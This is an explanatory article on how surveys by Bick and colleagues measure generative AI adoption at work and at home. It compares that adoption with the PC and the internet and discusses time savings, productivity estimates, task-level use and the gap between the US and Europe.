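A yes-or-no question counts someone who tried a chatbot once for a work email the same as someone who depends on it all day. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu objected that the figures did not separate productive uses from "occasional/frivolous" ones. The survey's follow-up questions about how often and how long people use AI partly address this objection, but the 39% figure does not measure how much AI matters to the economy. The question could also miss people who use AI inside other software without knowing it.

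Using an online panel is a bigger problem for measuring AI use than for measuring employment, because people who take surveys online may be unusually comfortable with technology. Bick and his co-authors now also weight by occupation. Managers were overrepresented in the raw sample, and about half of them used AI at work, so without these weights the estimate of AI use would probably have been too high.

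To check their results, Bick and colleagues asked the same questions in December 2024 through a different company's panel. In that panel, 40.7% of people used generative AI, compared with 39.6% in the combined August and November waves of the RPS. The agreement is reassuring, but the second panel was also online and could share the same bias.

A Pew Research Center survey is a better test, since Pew drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT. The RPS figure for August and November was 29%. Use had probably grown in between, so the RPS does not seem to overstate use by much. However, this comparison covers only ChatGPT and does not cover use at work.

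### Was AI faster than the PC and the internet?

Copying the CPS wording allowed Bick, Blandin and Deming to compare AI with older technologies. They measured each technology's adoption from the release of what they considered its first mass-market product. The internet had no single product, so they counted from the month when the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, shut down its NSFNet network and allowed the internet to carry commercial traffic.

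| Technology | Starting point | First comparison | Overall use | Use at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, August 1981 | Year 3 | 20% | 25% |
| Internet | Commercial traffic, April 1995 | Year 2 | 20% | not known |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Year 2 | 39% | 28% |

Overall, AI is well ahead of the PC, almost entirely because of use outside work. About a third of adults used AI outside work, compared with 5% for computers in 1984. Home computers were expensive, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. Deming also points out that AI could spread quickly because people already had computers and the internet.

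The starting dates are open to argument. Counting from 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular computers came out, would make the PC's spread look slower and AI's lead larger. Bick and colleagues mention this in a footnote, where they also say they chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. Counting AI's spread from before ChatGPT's release would make its lead look smaller, though few people outside the industry used such tools before then.

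At work, generative AI and the PC spread at much closer rates, and the data cannot show for certain which was faster. The CPS did not ask about computers before 1984, so nobody knows how many workers used them in year two. AI reached a slightly higher share in less time, which suggests it spread somewhat faster. The 1984 question covered any computer, so its 25% presumably also includes people using terminals connected to the large office machines that predate the PC. But the word "directly" in the question may have kept some people from saying yes.

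The same kinds of workers took up generative AI and computers early, except that the gender gap was reversed. In the combined 2024 waves, workers with a bachelor's degree were about twice as likely to use AI as those without one, almost the same ratio as for computers in 1984. Men used AI at work more than women did (29% against 24%), whereas women had used computers more than men (30% against 22%) because so many of them worked as secretaries and in other office jobs.

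In the September 2024 abstract of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick and colleagues wrote that Americans had adopted generative AI faster than the PC and the internet. They reported similar rates at work for AI and the PC in the body of the paper, but not in the abstract. In the February 2025 revision, they added the distinction to the abstract, writing that adoption at work had been "as fast as" the PC and that only overall adoption had been faster. They also pooled the August and November waves, which lowered the estimated share of workers using AI for their job from 28.0% to 26.5%. The June 2025 draft kept the new wording, and *Management Science* published the paper in 2026.

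## What the surveys show about AI at work, and what Bick concludes

In August 2026, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and 40.5% of workers used it for their job. Workers spent 5.3% of all work hours using AI and estimated that it saved them 2.1% of their hours. These are the latest RPS results on Harvard's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, a website that Bick and Blandin run with Deming and the university's Project on Workforce, with funding from Walmart.

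### Users and hours

The 40.5% figure for adoption at work in August 2026 is hard to reconcile with the roughly 44% that the tracker uses for the same month when it compares AI with the PC. The 44% may come from an earlier wave, since Bick and colleagues' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports 45% for May. But then adoption would have fallen by more than four points in three months, which chance alone would rarely produce with about 3,700 workers in each wave. The 40.5% seems more likely to reflect a narrower definition, such as use in the past week, than a sudden drop in use at work, because overall use hardly changed from 62% in May.

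The starting point of the series is also unclear. In 2025 the survey team reported that overall adoption had risen by 10 points in a year to 54.6%, which puts August 2024 at 44.6%. But Bick and his co-authors had first published 39.4% for that month. They have presumably revised the 2024 data, perhaps by changing the weights, as they did with their pandemic estimates. Adoption has risen 21 points in two years if measured from the first published figure, or 16 if measured from the later baseline. Either way, growth has slowed, to about 6 points in the past year.

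Like Acemoglu, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to counting light users, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that doing so overstates how far AI has spread.

The survey measures hours of AI use by asking users how many days they used AI last week and for how long on those days, with ranges such as "1–4 hours" as answers. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues turned each range into a single number (2.5 hours for that one) and divided total hours of AI use by all hours worked, counting non-users as zero. The ranges are wide, so the estimate depends on the number chosen. For late 2024, the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* gave only a range, from 1.3% to 5.4% of all work hours.

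Narayanan and Kapoor's objection holds for the economy as a whole. Although 40.5% of workers use AI, its use takes up only about 5.3% of all work hours. But if those workers account for all of that time, the average user spends about 13% of their work hours using AI, or about five hours of a 40-hour week. According to the task study, that average has barely changed since November 2024, so AI's share of work hours has grown mainly because more people use it.

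### From hours saved to productivity

In November 2024, Bick and his co-authors asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) reported an average saving of 5.4% of users' hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. According to ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025), 20.5% of users saved four hours or more, as did 33.5% of daily users.

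Most workers had not used AI that week and so had saved nothing. Including them brings the saving down to 1.4% of all hours, according to a reprint of the Fed post in MacroBusiness' *Is AI a productivity disaster?* (2025). The two percentages imply that AI users worked about 26% of all hours:

5.4% × 0.26 ≈ 1.4% of all hours saved → 1.1% higher productivity

The last step uses an economic model to convert the saving in hours into a gain in output. The gain is smaller than the saving, presumably because output also depends on machines, buildings and other capital, which don't increase when workers save time. At the same ratio, the 2.1% saving in August 2026 would mean a productivity gain of about 1.6% since ChatGPT's release.

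Bick and his co-authors call this a potential gain. The actual gain is smaller if workers spend the saved time relaxing, which they can do as long as their employer does not know how much faster they work. Bick expects firms to demand more output once they find out. "Sooner or later, firms will realize it," he said in the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025). Workers may also misjudge how long a task would have taken them without AI.

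The estimate may also be too low. Some people use AI to do better work in the same time. And if a firm automates a task completely and lays off the people who did it, nobody is left in that job to report time savings. Bick and colleagues also scored answers cautiously in *Mind the Gap*, counting "less than 1 hour" as zero and "more than 4 hours" as five.

Bick and his co-authors also compared the time savings with the results of eight experiments and similar studies. In those studies, AI raised productivity by between 5% and 96%. The average was 31%, or 22% without the highest result, which came from a study of radiologists. Users across the seven countries in Bick's research saved 5.8% of their total hours, or about 0.6 hours for each hour they spent using AI. Bick and his co-authors call this broadly in line with the experiments, though the range is so wide that almost any plausible result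 would fit.

Executives have noticed much less. In a survey of nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, published in February 2026, nine in ten had seen no effect on their firm, according to a summary by the website AI Native Landscape. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Both surveys can be right, because a saving of 1% or 2% of staff hours would be hard to see in a firm's accounts, and wouldn't appear there if the staff kept the time for themselves.

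National statistics have the same problem, because they don't separate AI's contribution to productivity from other growth. US labor productivity rose by 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024. A 1.1% gain from AI since 2022 would be more than a quarter of that growth, but productivity also grew before ChatGPT. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, describes other St. Louis Fed research on nearly 490,000 corporate earnings calls. Like the official data, it shows no clear productivity gain from AI yet.

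### Which tasks people use AI for

What AI does for the economy also depends on the kind of work people use it for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues write the total gain as a sum over all tasks:

gain = Σ ω × a × g

Here ω is a task's share of all work, a is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and g is how much more productive AI makes those users at it. Suppose writing reports is 10% of all work, 40% of the people who write them use AI, and AI makes those people 25% more productive. Using AI for this task then raises output by 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 1%.

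Bick and colleagues surveyed people about which tasks they use AI for, in four waves from August 2025 to May 2026. Nobody can answer questions about thousands of possible tasks, so people first give their occupation and then see the ten most important tasks for it, taken from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They tick the tasks they do (4.7 on average) and then the ones for which they regularly use AI.

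Bick and his coauthors describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations have an adoption rate above 20%, but only about 15% have one above 70%. The task with the highest adoption rate is reading documents for technical information, at 61%. Among computer and information research scientists, 87% use AI at work, compared with 8% of receptionists.

People who do the same work differ a great deal in whether they use AI for it. The task explains only 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Accounting for the individual worker as well raises this to 44%, because some people use AI for much more of their work than others do. Age, sex, race and education account for little of the increase.

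Bick and colleagues think part of the reason is learning, since someone who has worked out how to use AI for one task can apply that to the next. People who had been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, but that could just mean that enthusiasts start early. So they also looked at people whose other tasks are ones that most workers use AI for, whatever those people's own attitude to it. A 10-point rise in AI use on a worker's other tasks went with a rise of 5 to 7 points on the task in question. This is better evidence for learning, but it fails if keen users choose jobs with such tasks, and in their main results they could control only for broad occupation groups.

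#### Exposure scores

Before anyone had measured AI adoption, economists relied on exposure scores, which predict how much AI could affect an occupation or task. Bick and colleagues compared six of these scores with actual use. The best, by Felten, Raj and Seamans, explains 53% of the variation in adoption between occupations, while the worst, from 2018, explains less than 1%.

The predictions are furthest off for office work. One widely used score implies that 54% of receptionists and 61% of customer service representatives would use AI, but only 8% and 30% do. Confidentiality rules and rigid procedures may hold them back. Low use today does not refute a score of this kind, because it predicts what AI could do. But the score is a poor substitute for data on actual use in studies of how AI has already affected jobs.

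Some of the survey results showing higher AI use than predicted look doubtful. They include 61% of construction equipment operators and 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers using AI at work. Bick and colleagues suggest that people in these jobs have more freedom in how they work. For the laundry workers, chance or careless answers seem at least as likely an explanation, because an occupation needs only 20 respondents to enter the ranking. With 20 respondents, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

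#### Chat logs

AI companies study the same question by sorting their users' conversations into tasks. Across 332 tasks, their results correlate only weakly with the survey's (0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft) and with one another's (0.08 to 0.38).

Editing, for example, makes up 15.1% of OpenAI's chats but 0.1% of AI use in the survey. O*NET lists editing as a separate task only in occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. It counts an economics professor's editing of a paper as research, but software that has only the chat, and not the user's occupation, will probably classify it as editing. Bick and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use chat logs to work out which occupations use AI most, as several recent labor market studies have done.

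That conclusion is sound, but the 0.1% is no better as a measure of how much people edit with AI, because most respondents never see editing on their list of ten tasks. When earlier waves of the survey asked about basic activities instead, writing came first, as it does in OpenAI's data. The chat logs are the better source for what people type into AI, while the survey is better for finding out which jobs it helps with.

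### Europe and the United States

Bick, Blandin and Deming wrote *Mind the Gap* with Fuchs-Schündeln, Bick's co-author on the earlier comparisons of working hours, and Jonas Jessen of the WZB research center in Berlin. They surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in mid-2025 and again in early 2026, using a different online panel than the RPS does. They presented the results on March 27, 2026, at a conference of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

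| Measure | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job, early 2026 | 43% | 32% |
| Time savings as a share of all work hours, 2025–26 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Firms that use any AI to produce goods or services, early 2025 | 7% | 4% |

The European worker figures are averages for the six countries, while the firm figure covers the EU. Adoption among workers ranges from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. American users also spend more time on AI than European users, so the gap in hours is wider than the gap in adoption. AI takes up 5.2% of work hours in the United States, about twice the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

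#### The role of employers

Bick and colleagues first calculated that the gap would shrink by 55% on average if European countries had the American mix of workers, industries and firm sizes. Sweden would catch up completely, while the United Kingdom would fall further behind.

They then added whether employers encourage their staff to use AI, which alone accounts for 80% of the gap. The two shares add up to more than 100% because they come from separate calculations and overlap, presumably since encouragement is more common in some industries and in larger firms. Among workers whose employer provided neither AI training nor tools, 47% of those encouraged to use AI had taken it up, compared with 10% of the rest. Providing tools mattered less, and training made no difference once encouragement and tools were taken into account.

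The 80% is easy to overinterpret, because employers probably encourage AI where it is most useful, and workers who already use AI are more likely to notice the encouragement. Raffaella Sadun of Harvard Business School, in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, asked why European firms encourage AI less. These firms may be adapting sensibly to their labor laws and regulations, or they may be badly informed and slow to experiment, and a government would respond differently in each case.

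The other discussant, Mert Demirer of MIT (2026), in *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"*, pointed out that Americans also use AI more in their private lives (61%, against 43% to 55% in the European countries). Differences between employers cannot easily explain that gap, although the task study suggests that people who start using AI at work later use it at home. Demirer thinks workers often bring AI into a firm themselves, as they once did with PCs, and that regulation may also hold Europe back. In Demirer's own research, European firms' use of information technology fell by 20% relative to American firms' after the EU's data protection law took effect.

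Sadun also doubted that anyone knows the size of the gap, because surveys define "adoption" so differently. In the executive survey, 78% of American firms and 65% of German firms use AI. In the EU's own survey of firms, the German figure is 26%. Bick and colleagues suspect that the executive survey includes too many large firms and that asking executives about their personal use of AI first affects their answers about the firm.

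#### Productivity and jobs

Bick and colleagues looked for AI's effects in official statistics by comparing industries in 29 European countries, allowing for the usual growth of each country and industry. Where AI adoption by firms was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew by an extra 2.2 to 5.2 points between 2022 and 2024. In the United States, productivity grew by an extra 2.9 points from late 2022 to late 2025 where adoption by workers was 10 points higher. As a check, they repeated the European comparison for 2015 to 2019, before generative AI, and found no such link.

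These effects are suspiciously large. American users save about 6% of their hours, so 10 more users per 100 workers should save about 0.6% of all hours, but the American estimate is nearly five times that. Either workers don't notice most of what AI does for them, or the industries that took up AI were also speeding up for other reasons. The timing in Europe suggests the second explanation. The share of EU firms using AI was about 8% in both 2021 and 2023, and much of the later rise, to 20% in early 2025, came near the end of the period or after it. The check for 2015 to 2019 cannot rule out causes that appeared only after the pandemic.

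The same method showed no clear effect on employment in Europe or the United States. The European estimates since 2019 are all negative, but none is statistically significant, so they are consistent with modest job losses or with none.

### Bick's own views

Bick has discussed these findings in two interviews. In October 2025 he told the St. Louis Fed that the PC is "a good reference point" for AI. Industries that adopted PCs early stayed ahead and had the largest wage growth. He also said that losing an occupation, as switchboard operators and typists did, is "tremendously costly" for workers, who may have to start again without most of their skills. He recommended teaching people to use AI, retraining those whose jobs may disappear, and directing education toward tasks AI does badly.

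The PC is a better guide to how AI spreads than to how it will affect jobs, because a PC needed someone to operate it, while firms may use AI to automate whole tasks. Bick did not treat the comparison as a forecast. He said AI was making economists more productive without replacing them, but added, "Maybe at some point it will get there."

Bick had the cross-country results by his second interview, the Brookings podcast *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?*, recorded on May 28, 2026. He called the agreement between the industry data, workers' reports and experiments "very encouraging", but stressed that the industry results are correlations and warned against extrapolating from industries to whole economies. He was more careful there than in *Mind the Gap*, where he and his co-authors scale up the American estimate to suggest that higher adoption could have given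 the United States 3.2 points more productivity growth than Europe since 2022.

He said that finding no overall effect on jobs does not rule out effects on some people, and that young people starting out in occupations where AI can do much of the work "might have a harder time finding a job now than a few years ago".

The policy advice in the podcast came from Blandin, who argued for a good safety net and rules that do not hinder adoption. Blandin also expects the largest gains only once firms reorganize their work around AI, as factories did with electricity about 40 years after electric motors became available. Deming was likewise speaking for himself when he expressed optimism about AI in interviews about the first survey.

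Bick made no predictions in the 2025 interview, but he said robots that can learn tasks could replace manual workers too.
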